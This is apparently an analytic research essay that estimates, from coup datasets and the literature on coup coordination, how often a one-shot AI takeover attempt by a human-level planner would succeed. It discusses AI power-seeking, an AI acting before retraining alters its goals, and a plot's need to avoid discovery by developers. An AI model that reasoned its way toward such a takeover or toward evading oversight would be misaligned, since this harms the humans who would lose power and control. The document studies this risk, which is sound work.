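# How often coups, revolutions and surprise attacks succeed, and what that implies for an AI takeover attempt

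## The question, and how a success rate is counted

Political scientists keep lists of coups, revolutions and rebellions, and military historians keep lists of surprise attacks. We can use these lists to work out how often such attempts succeeded. The success rates are relevant to how likely an AI system would be to seize power in a single attempt if it planned no better than the best humans.

Here, an AI takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control over human society against the will of humans. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) sets out the case for worrying about this premise by premise. It first claims that it will become possible and affordable to build systems that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power over humans would bring them. It then argues that developers will find it much harder to build such systems without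 unintended power-seeking than to build ones that merely look attractive to deploy. The last steps are that some deployed systems will seek power in damaging ways, and that their combined power-seeking will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity.

Many accounts of AI takeover assume that the AI has better judgement than any person. PauseAI's *AI takeover*, a campaign group's summary of the case, assumes a superintelligence, a system that surpasses all humans in virtually every domain, and concludes that its attempt would probably succeed. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* concerns people who might use AI to seize a state, and also focuses on systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as strategic planning and cyber offence. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman dispute that an AI would win by out-planning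 everybody in a game of "3-dimensional chess". If they are right about planning, the record of human attempts to seize power is relevant evidence, because people have made a great many of them with ordinary foresight.

### The argument under test

A human-level planner is a person, group or AI with no better foresight than the best humans.

1. A human-level planner succeeds about as often as human planners do.
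2. Humans who try to take power in a single attempt succeed a good deal less than always.
3. Failure is costly to the planner.
4. So a human-level AI would hold back or, if it went ahead, would quite possibly fail.

The rival reading is from the point of view of the people who would lose power, not the planner. For them, a success rate near one half is a very high chance of an irreversible catastrophe.

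Carlsmith supplies much of the reasoning behind premises 3 and 4. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, he points out that the classic argument depends heavily on the assumption that some AIs could take over very easily, by many different routes. If the chance of success is well below 100 percent, whether an AI would try also depends on how bad it would consider a failed takeover, and how much better a successful one would be for it than the best outcome it could reach without trying. A commenter on the essay argues that if powerful agents with different values always had reason to take over by violence, history would contain far more violent takeover attempts than it does.

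That observation fits premise 4, but it fits other explanations equally well. People may refrain because they expect to lose, because they have consciences, or because nobody will join them. Carlsmith notes in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* that no human today could take over the world without the cooperation of other humans. An AI might lack some of these restraints. It might also act on poor odds because, as *Can the AI afford to wait?* argues, further training may change its goals before better odds arrive.

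Premise 1 depends on what foresight covers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a useful account of it as strategic competence, the ability to anticipate how other agents will respond, allocate resources, revise plans and adapt when the first actions fail. The paper separates this from the ability to solve technical problems. A system could write software better than any engineer and still be bad at predicting whether a particular colonel will obey an order.

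A human-level planner is defined only by its foresight, so such an AI may still work faster than a person or run many copies of itself. Two of the dangers on Forethought's list, a workforce loyal to a single leader and secret loyalties that are hard to detect, don't require exceptional foresight. Premise 1 therefore implicitly assumes that foresight is most of what separates successful plots from failed ones. If secrecy or numbers matter more, human success rates could be a poor guide to an AI that plans no better than a general.

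### One attempt, and which past cases resemble it

A one-shot attempt is one that leaves the planner no second chance if it fails. Having only one try can greatly lower the planner's chance of success. If each try has a 45 percent chance of success and the tries are independent, a planner who can try three times has a 1 − 0.55³, or about 83 percent, chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 45 percent for a planner who gets one try.

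Carlsmith's similar-sounding phrase "first critical try" describes the human side. He ties it to the first point at which an AI, or a set of AIs, has what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, which is roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if it tries. From then on, human safety depends on what the AI chooses to do. The AI in the argument under test has no such advantage, because its attempt might fail. A failed attempt may end the AI without ending humans' chances, since humans could, as Carlsmith says, catch an AI attempting to take over and learn from it.

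To estimate the chance that such an attempt succeeds, a forecaster looks for a base rate, the share of past cases of a given kind that had a given outcome. The past cases that the forecaster treats as similar to the attempt are called the reference class. Most disagreements about the estimate are disagreements about which cases belong in that class.

Some writers on AI risk already cite coups as precedents. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the Chilean coup of 11 September 1973 as a precedent for a sudden AI takeover. Chile's military overthrew President Salvador Allende six months after his coalition had raised its share of the congressional vote to 44 percent, and he could do little to stop the armed forces from defecting. The paper acknowledges that humans carried out the entire coup, but suggests that an autonomous AI might one day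 orchestrate something similar through remote coordination. One coup, picked because it succeeded, can't show how often coups succeed. The plotters in Chile were also the army itself, whereas an AI would have to win soldiers over or do without them.

*AGI catastrophe and takeover* tries to estimate the risk from reference classes, including the fate of other species. One reader suggested that the other kinds of human alive when *Homo sapiens* arrived were a better comparison because, unlike mammoths, they competed with the newcomers for the same resources. The reply was that the base rate there is very unclear, and probably close to the one for species in general. A class in which *Homo sapiens* is the newcomer involves a large gap in foresight, so it suits worries about superintelligence. For an AI that plans at human level, contests between humans are the closer match.

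### A hundred invented plots

Choosing a class of events does not determine its success rate. Suppose historians of an imaginary country have a complete record of 100 plots to seize the capital. In 25 of them, the plotters gave up before acting. In 15, the police made arrests before anyone acted. The other 60 groups sent armed men into the streets. Of these, 36 held the capital for at least a day, 27 for at least a week, and 12 for at least five years.

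The plots that ended early are conspiracies, meaning someone exposed them or the plotters abandoned them before any overt move. The 60 are attempts, meaning someone had begun an overt move to take power or win by force.

| Meaning of success | Plots that reach it | Share of all 100 plots | Share of the 75 that were exposed or went ahead | Share of the 60 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the capital for a day | 36 | 36% | 48% | 60% |
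| Holds it for a week | 27 | 27% | 36% | 45% |
| Holds it for five years | 12 | 12% | 16% | 20% |

The same history can correctly yield a success rate of 12 percent or 60 percent, depending on which plots are counted. The right figure to use depends on how far a plan has advanced. A planner on the night of the launch has already escaped exposure, so the right-hand column applies. Someone still deciding whether to recruit the first accomplice also risks arrest and should use the column to its left, which does not count plots that the planners quietly dropped as failures. An AI that has to prepare under the eyes of its developers also risks discovery, so a rate based on attempts alone would overstate its chances.

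The total, 100 in this example, is the figure historians know least about in practice. If another 50 plots had broken up without leaving any record, the true total would be 150 and the one-week rate 18 percent. If the government had invented 10 of the 15 plots it claimed to have exposed, the total would be 90 and the rate 30 percent. The rate among attempts stays at 45 percent in both cases, which is a strong reason to prefer it.

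Counting only launched attempts can overstate how often plots in general would succeed. If the 25 groups that gave up had gone ahead, and only 5 of them had held the city for a week, the one-week rate would be 32 out of 85, or about 38 percent, rather than 45 percent. This is a selection effect, because the record includes only attempts the planners judged worth making. The 45 percent rate may apply to an AI that picks its moment as carefully as human plotters do, but it applies less well to one that acts early because waiting is too risky.

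### What the real lists count

Scholars who compile coup lists have settled these questions in different ways. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, count only illegal and visible moves against the chief executive by soldiers or other members of the state's elite. They leave out plots and rumours because large news organisations often don't report them and governments have an incentive to invent or exaggerate them as a pretext for repression. In October 2000, for example, the Haitian government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot. The case is not on the list because nobody had tried to take over the government, and nobody can tell whether the officers ever would have. When Powell and Thyne checked the coups on 14 earlier lists, they removed 167 entries in which nobody had overtly challenged the executive. Powell still updates the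 data using the same definition.

Marshall and Marshall (2016), in *Coup d’État Events, 1946-2015*, sort events into successful coups, failed attempts, discovered plots and alleged plots. They are confident that their list of successes is comprehensive, describe their coverage of failed attempts as good, and call their coverage of plots more questionable. So a success rate that counts plots as well as overt attempts has a less reliable denominator.

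The Cline Center at the University of Illinois keeps a third list. Its *It Was an Attempted Coup* (2021), which classifies the storming of the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, distinguishes conspiracies, which someone thwarts before action begins, from attempted coups, in which action begins and fails, and successful coups. The center still counts the three separately. It also includes plotters from outside the state apparatus, whom Powell and Thyne exclude. Under a narrower rule, the Capitol attack might count as an insurgency or some other civil conflict. The center also revises its classifications. It moved a December 2022 event in Brazil from the attempts to the conspiracies, which slightly raises the success rate by removing one failure from the denominator. A later version added 66 events that Powell and Thyne had discarded.

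The definition of a plotter can also bias the success rate. Civilian politicians sometimes start a coup on their own, before they know whether the army will back them. Prime Minister Mamadou Dia tried this in Senegal in 1962 and failed because he could not gain support throughout the military. Powell and Thyne observe that a definition restricted to military plotters would miss his attempt, and would be more likely to leave out failures than successes.

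Definitions of success also vary. Powell and Thyne require the plotters to hold power for at least seven days, a threshold they call "somewhat arbitrary". The leaders of the Soviet coup of August 1991 removed President Mikhail Gorbachev for three days, so their coup fails this test but would pass a one-day test. Marshall and Marshall require a month of effective authority. The political scientist Rosemary O'Kane asked whether the conspirators had installed a government of their own choosing. Powell and Thyne think this test is sounder in theory but unworkable in practice, because it requires knowing what the plotters wanted. It is hard to say, for example, whether the leaders of the 2005 coup in Mauritania got what they wanted, since they held elections afterward and banned members of the military from standing.

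All of these standards for success fall far short of an AI takeover, which has to last, and of Carlsmith's end point, which is permanent and covers nearly everyone. A group that holds power for ten years has also held it for seven days, so for any one set of attempts, the seven-day success rate is at least as high as the rate for any longer period. This supports premise 2, because the published rates measure something much easier than lasting control of the world.

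### Kinds of evidence

Counts of coups give the best-documented base rate for a quick, mostly one-shot bid for power, and they can show how the odds change with the plotters' rank and access to troops. Revolutions and armed rebellions last weeks or years, so their leaders can correct mistakes. Comparing them with coups helps to show what a planner loses by having only one attempt. In covert operations and assassinations aimed at foreign governments, the planner is outside the state it attacks and may have plenty of money but few people there, which may be closer to an AI's position than a coup plotter's is. Records of surprise attacks can show how much secrecy and moving first help against a defender who expected something else, and whether early gains last.

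Formal models of when planners choose to act address the selection effect by estimating which attempts would appear in the historical record. The estimates are only as reliable as the models' assumptions about what planners know and what they would lose by failing. Case histories show how particular plans failed and whether better foresight would have saved them, but they cannot be used to estimate a success rate, because historians choose cases that are interesting.

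Measurements of AI systems bear most directly on premise 1. They can show how well current systems predict events and how often a system completes a long task on the first try. It is harder to say how far these results carry over to a contest against an opponent who fights back.

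## Coup attempts counted since 1945

The main lists of coups give success rates between 41 and 56 percent. The rates vary mostly because the lists differ in who counts as a plotter, how long a success must last, whether exposed plots are included, and how hard the compilers looked for failures.

### Building a list from other lists

Powell and Thyne merged 14 earlier lists of coups and matched up the duplicates, which left 1,259 alleged coups between 1950 and 2006. For 377 of these, at least two lists agreed on the exact date and outcome. Powell and Thyne checked the rest against newspapers and other historical accounts, and could confirm only 73. They found seven more by searching major news sources up to 2010, for a total of 457 attempts.

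Powell and Thyne rejected almost two-thirds of the alleged coups, often because an earlier scholar had defined the word more broadly. Besides the plots and rumours, they removed 153 cases of insurgent fighting, 52 self-coups (illegal moves by a sitting leader to gain or keep power), 43 popular protests, 25 assassination attempts and 18 operations by foreign governments or mercenaries. For example, they left out the FMLN rebels' first major offensive in El Salvador in 1981 because no part of the government joined in, although the rebels had urged soldiers to defect.

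For another 171 entries, they could find no evidence that anything had happened. This is a weak point in the list because 77 percent of their cited sources are New York Times articles, and a barracks revolt that collapses in an afternoon may never reach an American newspaper. To test for this, they checked whether the 171 cases clustered in particular regions or periods, and found no statistically significant pattern. That result is only partly reassuring because all 171 had appeared on earlier lists, so the test can't detect attempts that no scholar recorded.

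### The counts

Of the 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, 227 succeeded under the seven-day rule and 230 failed. A later edition of the data lists 491 attempts, of which 245 succeeded. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a study of how leaders gain and lose power, also reports 245 successes in these data, for 1950 to 2024.

The Cline Center has a much longer list. Version 2.2.2, released in February 2026, has 1,161 events, made up of 472 realized coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies.

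| List | Years | Succeeded | Failed | Conspiracies | Success rate among attempts | Success rate with conspiracies included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne, 2011 paper | 1950–2010 | 227 | 230 | not counted | 49.7% | – |
| Powell and Thyne, later edition | 1950–2023 | 245 | 246 | not counted | 49.9% | – |
| Cline Center, version 2.1.3 | 1945–2023 | 443 | 352 | 205 | 55.7% | 44.3% |
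| Cline Center, version 2.2.2 | 1945–early 2026 | 472 | 408 | 281 | 53.6% | 40.7% |

The last two columns differ only in the denominator. In version 2.2.2, the 472 successes are 53.6 percent of the 880 overt attempts and 40.7 percent of all 1,161 events.

With 491 cases, sampling error is small. If every attempt had the same chance of success and none affected any other, the standard error would be the square root of 0.499 × 0.501 / 491, or about 2.3 percentage points. A 95 percent interval would extend about 4.4 points each way, from 45.5 to 54.3 percent. The choice of list and denominator changes the estimate by more than that.

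The assumption of equal chances is also clearly false. In the later Powell and Thyne data, Venezuela has 13 attempts and no successes. If each attempt had an even chance, 13 straight failures would happen about once in 8,200 tries. Haiti had nine successes in 13 attempts, and Bolivia had 11 in 23. The overall success rate of about half is therefore an average over countries with very different odds, and knowing the plotters' country would allow a better estimate. The plotters' rank also matters. An AI has no country or rank to look up, so the average may be the best available starting point, but the true odds could be much higher or lower.

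Even the lowest success rate in the table is a serious risk to the leaders a coup would remove. But at the highest rate, planners would still fail more than four times in ten, so the counts support the premise that human planners are far from certain to succeed.

### Why the Cline Center's rate is higher

The Cline Center's list has nearly twice as many successes as Powell and Thyne's. *List of coups and coup attempts*, an unfinished draft by the Wikipedia editor SamuelRiv, reproduces the center's coding rules almost word for word, along with its events up to 2019. Under these rules, a coup is realized if it removes or displaces the incumbent, or ends the incumbent's ability to direct the government. The plotters don't have to take over the state themselves, and the rules set no minimum duration.

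In April 2002, for example, Venezuelan officers removed President Hugo Chávez, who was back in office within about two days. Under the seven-day rule, this counts as one failed attempt, while the Cline Center records two realized coups, the one that removed Chávez and the countercoup that restored him.

The center also counts several kinds of event that Powell and Thyne exclude, such as captures of the capital by rebels, popular revolts and self-coups. It also includes resignations made under an imminent threat of illegal removal. It lists King Gyanendra of Nepal, who seized control of his own government in February 2005, as the leader of a successful self-coup.

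Many of these categories are more likely to include successes than failures. When protesters force a president out, the event looks like a coup, but when the president sits out the protests, few people would call it a failed one. Likewise, rebels who never reach the capital are seen as fighting a civil war. The effect is visible in SamuelRiv's copy, which has 56 overt attempts between 1992 and 2019 that involved rebels, a popular revolt, a foreign power or a forced resignation, and 39 of them (70 percent) succeeded. Another 95 attempts, mostly by soldiers, palace insiders and small groups of dissidents, had none of those features and were not self-coups, and 36 of them (38 percent) succeeded.

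The 38 percent may be unreliable because it comes from a copy of an early edition and the center's labels partly depend on how events turned out. Still, an AI making a single quick bid for power without a mass movement behind it would look more like the second group than the first, so 53.6 percent is probably too high an estimate of its chance of success.

### Stricter rules and a different question

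Marshall and Marshall, who compile their list at the Center for Systemic Peace, are stricter than either of the others. Besides a month in power, they require a substantial change in both the leadership and the policies of the previous regime, so a coup that replaced one general with another who governed in the same way might not qualify. They started from Keesing's Record of World Events, a digest of world news, and checked it against several other datasets, including Powell and Thyne's in 2011.

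They include only countries whose population passed 500,000 at some point in the period. That leaves out Seychelles, whose successful 1977 coup is on Powell and Thyne's list.

Marshall and Marshall keep separate lists of leaders who fell in other ways. The lists include the Taliban's capture of Kabul in September 1996, the resignation of the Georgian president Eduard Shevardnadze in November 2003 and the fall of Hosni Mubarak in Egypt in February 2011. The Cline Center counts all three as realized coups. The Center for Systemic Peace's *Coup Data Codebook 2018*, which extends the lists to 2018, adds that coerced resignations can include impeachment proceedings, even if they fail to remove the leader.

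Colpus, which the political scientists John Chin, David Carter and Joseph Wright published in 2021, classifies coups by type. It mainly separates coups that change the regime, meaning the group that rules and the rules by which it governs, from coups that replace the leader but leave the same group in charge. The other lists count both as coups without separating them. An AI takeover would be an extreme change of regime, so a success rate that includes changes of leader within the same ruling group partly measures something easier. Removing an unpopular general on behalf of the other generals requires far less cooperation from the rest of society than replacing all of them.

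### Missing failures and missing plots

The two Cline Center editions in the table are two years apart, but the newer one has 161 more events, few of which are new coups. The center found 66 by going through the cases that Powell and Thyne had discarded and 47 by going through Colpus. The other 48 came from its annual reviews.

Most of the additions were failed attempts or conspiracies. The number of realized coups rose by 29, failed attempts by 56 and conspiracies by 76. These are net changes, since the center also recoded a few old events. Only about a third of the overt attempts it added had succeeded, compared with 56 percent of those already on the list, so the success rate among attempts fell by two percentage points and the rate that includes conspiracies by almost four.

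This is what we would expect if successes are easier to find than failures, since a change of president makes the news everywhere. When historians search harder, they mostly find failures, so published success rates are probably still too high. Other researchers found something similar when they rechecked the cases collected by Powell and Thyne. The coup appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* (2017) has a section on failed attempts missing from their data, but none on missing successes.

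Conspiracies are harder to count than failed attempts. The Cline Center includes only conspiracies that someone thwarted, so it would leave out a plot that the conspirators abandoned, even if one of them later described it in a memoir. The center also requires at least two sources for each event, and a secret plot often won't have them.

So at least 281 plots failed before any overt move, and 40.7 percent overstates the chance that a plot succeeds, measured from its beginning. For the true rate to be 30 percent, the list would have to be missing 412 plots. It could be missing that many, since the center raised its count of conspiracies by 37 percent in two years, mainly by reexamining old cases.

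Invented plots have the opposite effect. Marshall and Marshall's separate category for alleged plots may catch some of them, since allegations usually involve less formal legal proceedings. Nobody knows how many of the Cline Center's 281 conspiracies were invented. Even if all of them were, removing them would only raise the success rate to the 53.6 percent found for overt attempts, whereas the number of unrecorded plots has no such limit.

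The number of recorded conspiracies also varies in ways that are hard to attribute to the plotters. SamuelRiv's copy of the data lists 12 conspiracies and 74 overt attempts between 1992 and 1999, and 24 conspiracies and 52 overt attempts in the following decade. Governments may have announced more plots, or news of them may have become easier for researchers to find. That is at least as likely as plotters having become worse at keeping secrets.

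### Rarer attempts, similar odds

Coups have become much less common. Powell and Thyne's count peaked in the mid-1960s, with smaller peaks in the mid-1970s and early 1990s. In both 1963 and 1966, 12 coups succeeded. Powell and Thyne found about 7.5 attempts a year from 1950 to 2010, but the later edition adds only 34 for the next 13 years, or about 2.6 a year. Since 1950, countries have averaged roughly one attempt every 25 years.

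The success rate has risen and fallen without a clear trend. In Powell and Thyne's data, it peaked around 1970 and again around 1980, then declined until about 2000. The Cline Center events in SamuelRiv's copy show a similar fall in attempts over the last three decades.

| Years | Attempts | Attempts per year | Succeeded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–1999 | 74 | 9.3 | 43 | 58% |
| 2000–2009 | 52 | 5.2 | 23 | 44% |
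| 2010–2019 | 36 | 3.6 | 17 | 47% |

Attempts per year fell by about 60 percent between the 1990s and the 2010s. The success rate also fell, by 11 percentage points, but that drop is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance.

Powell and Thyne saw signs of the opposite trend, since 12 of the 18 attempts since 2003, or 67 percent, had succeeded. They took this as evidence that coups remained a serious threat even as they became rarer. There are two reasons to doubt that the odds had improved. If the true success rate were one half, 12 or more of 18 attempts would succeed about 12 percent of the time, and more often still if the starting year was chosen because the rate jumped there. The copy of the Cline Center's list also has more events for 2003 to 2010, with 17 successes and 15 failures, a success rate of 53 percent. Some of the additional failures are listed because the center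 uses a broader definition, but including them removes much of the apparent rise.

Regional differences are small as well. Powell and Thyne's success rates for 1950 to 2010 were 51.5 percent in Africa (169 attempts), 48.3 percent in the Americas (145), 45.8 percent in the Middle East (72), 55.9 percent in Asia (59) and 33.3 percent in Europe (12). If all five regions had the same underlying rate, chance alone would produce differences at least this large more than half the time. The number of attempts varies far more, and Africa and the Americas account for more than two-thirds of the total. Europe had only four successful coups in those 61 years.

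If plotters go ahead only when the odds look tolerable, it is easier to explain why the success rate has stayed stable while the number of attempts has fallen sharply.

### The African coups since 2020

Coups have become more frequent in Africa since 2020. Soldiers took power and kept it for more than a week in ten successful coups: in Mali in 2020 and 2021, in Guinea and Sudan in 2021, twice in Burkina Faso in 2022, in Niger and Gabon in 2023, and in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau in late 2025.

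The failed attempts, which attracted less attention, were in Niger and Sudan in 2021, Guinea-Bissau and São Tomé and Príncipe in 2022, Sierra Leone in 2023, the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2024, Benin in December 2025 and Niger in August 2026. By this count, 10 of 18 attempts succeeded, or 56 percent.

The tally depends on a few contested cases. An exile led the attempt in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, so Powell and Thyne's definition would probably exclude it. In Chad, the army installed the president's son after rebels killed his father in April 2021, which some people call a coup. Dropping the Congo attempt and adding Chad would give 11 of 18, or 61 percent. The tally may also omit less well-known failures, and including them would lower the rate.

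The Cline Center wrongly labelled one event as a conspiracy in its edition of 10 February 2026 and published a correction a week later. The event's code number suggests that it was the Guinea-Bissau case of 26 November 2025.

The most recent attempt came on 29 August 2026 in Niger, against General Abdourahamane Tchiani, who took power in the 2023 coup. According to state media, cited in The National's *Niger crushes mutiny attempt at key airbase* (2026), hundreds of disaffected soldiers attacked an airbase, and forces loyal to Tchiani recaptured it within hours. allAfrica's *Niger Coup Attempt* (2026) reports that Russian paramilitaries helped the loyalists. Powell and Thyne provisionally added the attempt to their data the same day and promised to code the outcome within a week. Under their rule it is a failure. They also announced larger updates that will lead to "substantial revisions",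 so the totals of 491 and 245 may soon change.

The political scientist Salah Ben Hammou argues in allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) that the wars that helped bring the Sahel's juntas to power may now threaten their rule. Tchiani justified his coup in Niger by pointing to the previous government's failure against jihadist insurgents. Security has deteriorated since, and junior officers and frontline soldiers suffer the most from it. The soldiers who rebelled in August included troops from the south-west, where one of the insurgent groups has inflicted some of the army's heaviest losses.

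A coup can therefore count as a success even if its leader remains vulnerable to the next one. Paul-Henri Damiba took power in Burkina Faso in January 2022 and lost it to another officer that September. Both coups are among the ten successes.

The number of successful coups in Africa has risen since 2020, mainly because there have been more attempts. There is no good evidence that the average attempt has become more likely to succeed. Somewhat more than half of the attempts since 2020 have succeeded, but there were fewer than 20, so chance could easily produce that rate even if the long-run rate had not changed.

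## How the plotters' position changes the odds

About half of coup attempts succeed overall, but the rate is about three in four for officers who already belong to the ruling circle and less than one in three for officers outside it.

### Insiders and outsiders

*Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) measures this gap with the Coup Agency and Mechanisms dataset, which covers all countries from 1950 to 2017. The dataset starts from Powell and Thyne's list, drops 34 events and adds 37. The dropped events include coups with civilian leaders, mutinies whose leaders didn't want to take over the government, and cases where the researchers couldn't identify the plotters. The dataset also requires plotters to hold power for ten days instead of seven.

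They then sorted the attempts by their leaders' position in the regime. Elite officers are defence ministers, chiefs of staff, heads of the armed services and members of ruling juntas. All other military plotters are combat officers, whose service is a job that gives them no share in political power.

| Plotters | Attempts | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite officers (political insiders) | 191 | 146 | 45 | 76.4% |
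| Combat officers (political outsiders) | 286 | 83 | 203 | 29.0% |
| All | 477 | 229 | 248 | 48.0% |

The gap in success rates is 47 percentage points, with a standard error of about four, so chance can't explain it. The outsiders' success rate may be too high, since a failed sergeants' revolt is more likely to go unrecorded than a failed coup by a defence minister.

Whether a plotter counts as an insider depends on political position, not rank. The Egyptian coup that Colonel Gamal Abdel Nasser led in 1952 counts as an outsider's, even though a general took part. When Nasser pushed that general aside in 1954, he was still a colonel but now sat on the ruling junta, so the second coup counts as an insider's. Such mismatches are common. Generals were among the plotters in 49 of the outsiders' coups, and 40 of the insiders' coups had no general.

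Sorting by rank gives a similar picture. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, of which 238 succeeded. Hale's *The Turkish Military in Politics, and the Attempted Coup of 15-16 July* (2018) reports Singh's success rates as almost 70 percent for generals, just over 40 percent for majors and colonels, and under 30 percent for junior officers, sergeants and enlisted men. Majors, colonels and the lower ranks made 197 of the attempts. Generals probably didn't make all of the other 274, because the three rates would then imply more successes than Singh counted.

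Whether coup leaders are sorted by rank or by position affects which group appears to lead the most coups. *Coup Leaders*, by Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, sorts the coups of 1950 to 2020 by rank and finds that senior officers are the largest group of leaders. Albrecht and colleagues sort by position, and in their data outsiders led 60 percent of attempts. Position also distinguishes successful attempts from failed ones more sharply than rank does, which suggests that belonging to the ruling circle helps a plotter in ways that rank alone does not.

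The mix of insiders and outsiders can account for most of the small differences between regions. If insiders succeeded 76.4 percent of the time and outsiders 29 percent in every region, the expected number of successes in each region would depend only on how many attempts each group made there.

| Region | Attempts | Led by outsiders | Expected successes | Actual successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
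| Sub-Saharan Africa | 181 | 119 | 82 | 83 |
| Americas | 142 | 82 | 70 | 71 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 77 | 48 | 36 | 36 |
| Asia | 62 | 28 | 34 | 35 |
| Europe | 15 | 9 | 7 | 4 |

Only Europe is far off, and it had just 15 attempts. The regional rates were close together to begin with, so this is a weak test, but it gives no reason to think that plotters are better at coups in some regions than in others.

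Turkey allows a comparison within one country. Hale distinguishes coups that the top commanders organise through the normal chain of command from coups that a large part of the army opposes. In September 1980 the chief of the general staff, Kenan Evren, led the service chiefs in a successful takeover that no part of the army opposed. In February 1962 Colonel Talat Aydemir had the support of crucial units in the capital and at one point seemed about to take the presidential complex. But the chief of the general staff and most of the army opposed him, and he backed down. He tried again in May 1963 with less support and failed, and the state executed him. Middle-ranking officers succeeded in May 1960, but only after recruiting four generals late in their planning.

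Insiders usually have narrower aims, though. Albrecht and colleagues describe insiders' coups as struggles within a ruling coalition, which change its membership and keep authoritarian rule in place, whereas outsiders challenge the coalition itself. However, a switch from one autocratic regime to another became about seven times as likely in the years around an outsiders' coup and more than ten times as likely around an insiders' coup. These estimates include failed attempts, and outsiders fail far more often, so the estimates can't show which group changes more when it wins. To the extent that insiders only reshuffle a coalition, their 76 percent success rate applies to the easier kind of coup that Colpus classes separately.

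### Joining the side that will win

Singh explains the rank gap by treating a coup as a coordination problem. He argues that most officers want above all to end up on the winning side, because that protects them and their troops and avoids a civil war. Each officer's choice therefore depends more on what he expects the other officers to do than on his own view of the government.

The formal part of the argument, as The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains, uses a standard game called the battle of the sexes. The two players prefer different options, but both would rather make the same choice than different ones. An example with invented numbers applies this to a battalion commander. Being on the winning side is worth 1 to him and being on the losing side is worth 0. He prefers the government, so backing it is worth an extra 0.2 whoever wins. If he thinks the plotters will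 win with probability *p*, backing them is worth *p* and backing the government is worth (1 − *p*) + 0.2. He therefore joins the plotters if *p* exceeds 0.6, even though he would rather they lost.

Each commander's estimate of *p* depends on what he thinks the others believe. *Power Lies Trembling*, an essay reviewing Singh's book and two others, describes the result as a tipping point. If everybody expects 45 of 100 commanders to join and the tipping point is 50, fewer than 45 will join, and support keeps falling as the news spreads. If everybody expects 55, more than 55 join, and soon almost all of them do. A small push changes the outcome only when expectations are already close to the tipping point.

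Singh calls the plotters' task "making a fact", which means getting everyone to believe that the coup has already won, and to know that everyone else believes it too. Seniority helps because a general can call a meeting at which a few confident officers declare their support and the rest, unwilling to object first, stay silent. Each officer then takes the others' silence as agreement. In Ghana in 1978, almost all the senior commanders wanted to remove President Ignatius Acheampong, but a meeting without him would have looked suspicious. When Acheampong sent one general a letter criticising the command structure, the general used it as a pretext for a series of meetings, which ended with a bloodless coup in the president's office.

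### Why not a battle or a vote?

A rival account, best known from Edward Luttwak's handbook *Coup d'État*, treats a coup as a battle that the more competent side is likely to win. The handbook stresses secrecy, speed, intelligence and tactical skill. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, summarises Singh's reply that both sides belong to the same nation and want to rule the country without wrecking it. They hold back from using full force, and they usually surrender or flee when events turn against them.

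In an interview for WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumer's Handbook*, Singh added that stronger plotters tend to carry out quicker and less bloody coups, and that heavy violence is a sign of weakness. This is weak evidence against the battle account, because an overwhelmingly strong army also wins without firing much. Cases in which the side with less firepower won are stronger evidence. Jerry Rawlings, a low-ranking Ghanaian soldier, took power with fewer than a dozen armed men. The government had helped him by broadcasting warnings about him and pleas not to cooperate with him, which made it look frightened. In Moscow in August 1991, the plotters held most of the senior posts in the Soviet government and had surrounded the Russian parliament with far superior forces. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, spoke from inside the building while his allies spread rumours that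 the coup was failing. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey them, and called off the assault.

According to the other rival account, a coup works like a vote among soldiers, in which each officer backs the side he agrees with, so popular governments are safer. Singh spent 300 hours talking with participants in 10 Ghanaian coup attempts and analysed attempts worldwide from 1950 to 2000. In a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Are military coups based on popular opinion?* (2016), he concludes that "there is no evidence" that popular opinion affects coups, and no reason to think that plotters hesitate when the public is against them. Most of the officers he interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose. People who once backed a losing or unsavoury side have a motive to say this, so their testimony is weaker evidence than what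 plotters actually do. Plotters who seize a radio station mostly use it to announce that they have won or are bound to win, and spend less time arguing that their cause is just, which fits an audience of officers trying to guess the winner.

Singh's critics accept much of this but dispute how widely it applies. Seven of his eight detailed cases come from Ghana, as Orbach points out, and his data begin in 1950, so they omit the many coups of interwar Europe, China and Japan. Orbach's research on the German plot of July 1944 found that loyalty to Hitler was so strong that both sides thought the coup could work only if he died. In Tokyo in February 1936, junior officers with more than a thousand soldiers occupied much of the city centre, and some undecided officers were starting to side with them until the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down. Orbach takes these cases as evidence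 that ideology and civilians matter. They also suggest that one person's authority can determine what everyone expects.

In a review of *Seizing Power*, Sutton (2016) makes the sharper objection that Singh's statistical case rests on two correlations, which link success to the plotters' rank and to the outcomes of earlier coups in the same country. Generals may control more troops, in which case the battle account would also predict the rank gap. The Rawlings and Moscow cases count against that reading, but two cases can't settle it. *Power Lies Trembling* reasonably treats the three accounts as complementary. For example, if the Soviet plotters had caught Yeltsin in their first strike, a purely tactical success would have decided the contest over expectations.

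Generals owe their advantage to their post, whether they win because people believe them or because they command more soldiers, so the dispute matters less here than it might seem.

### When the plotter is already in charge

The sitting leader is the most privileged plotter. In *Power Grabs from the Top*, Goldsmith (2024) compiled 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022 from eight earlier datasets and his own research. He defines self-coups as rapid, illegal power grabs by national leaders who want to weaken the institutions that check them. He distinguishes these from incumbent takeovers, in which a leader gains power through small, nearly legal steps. He also found that earlier lists differed widely on which events qualify as self-coups.

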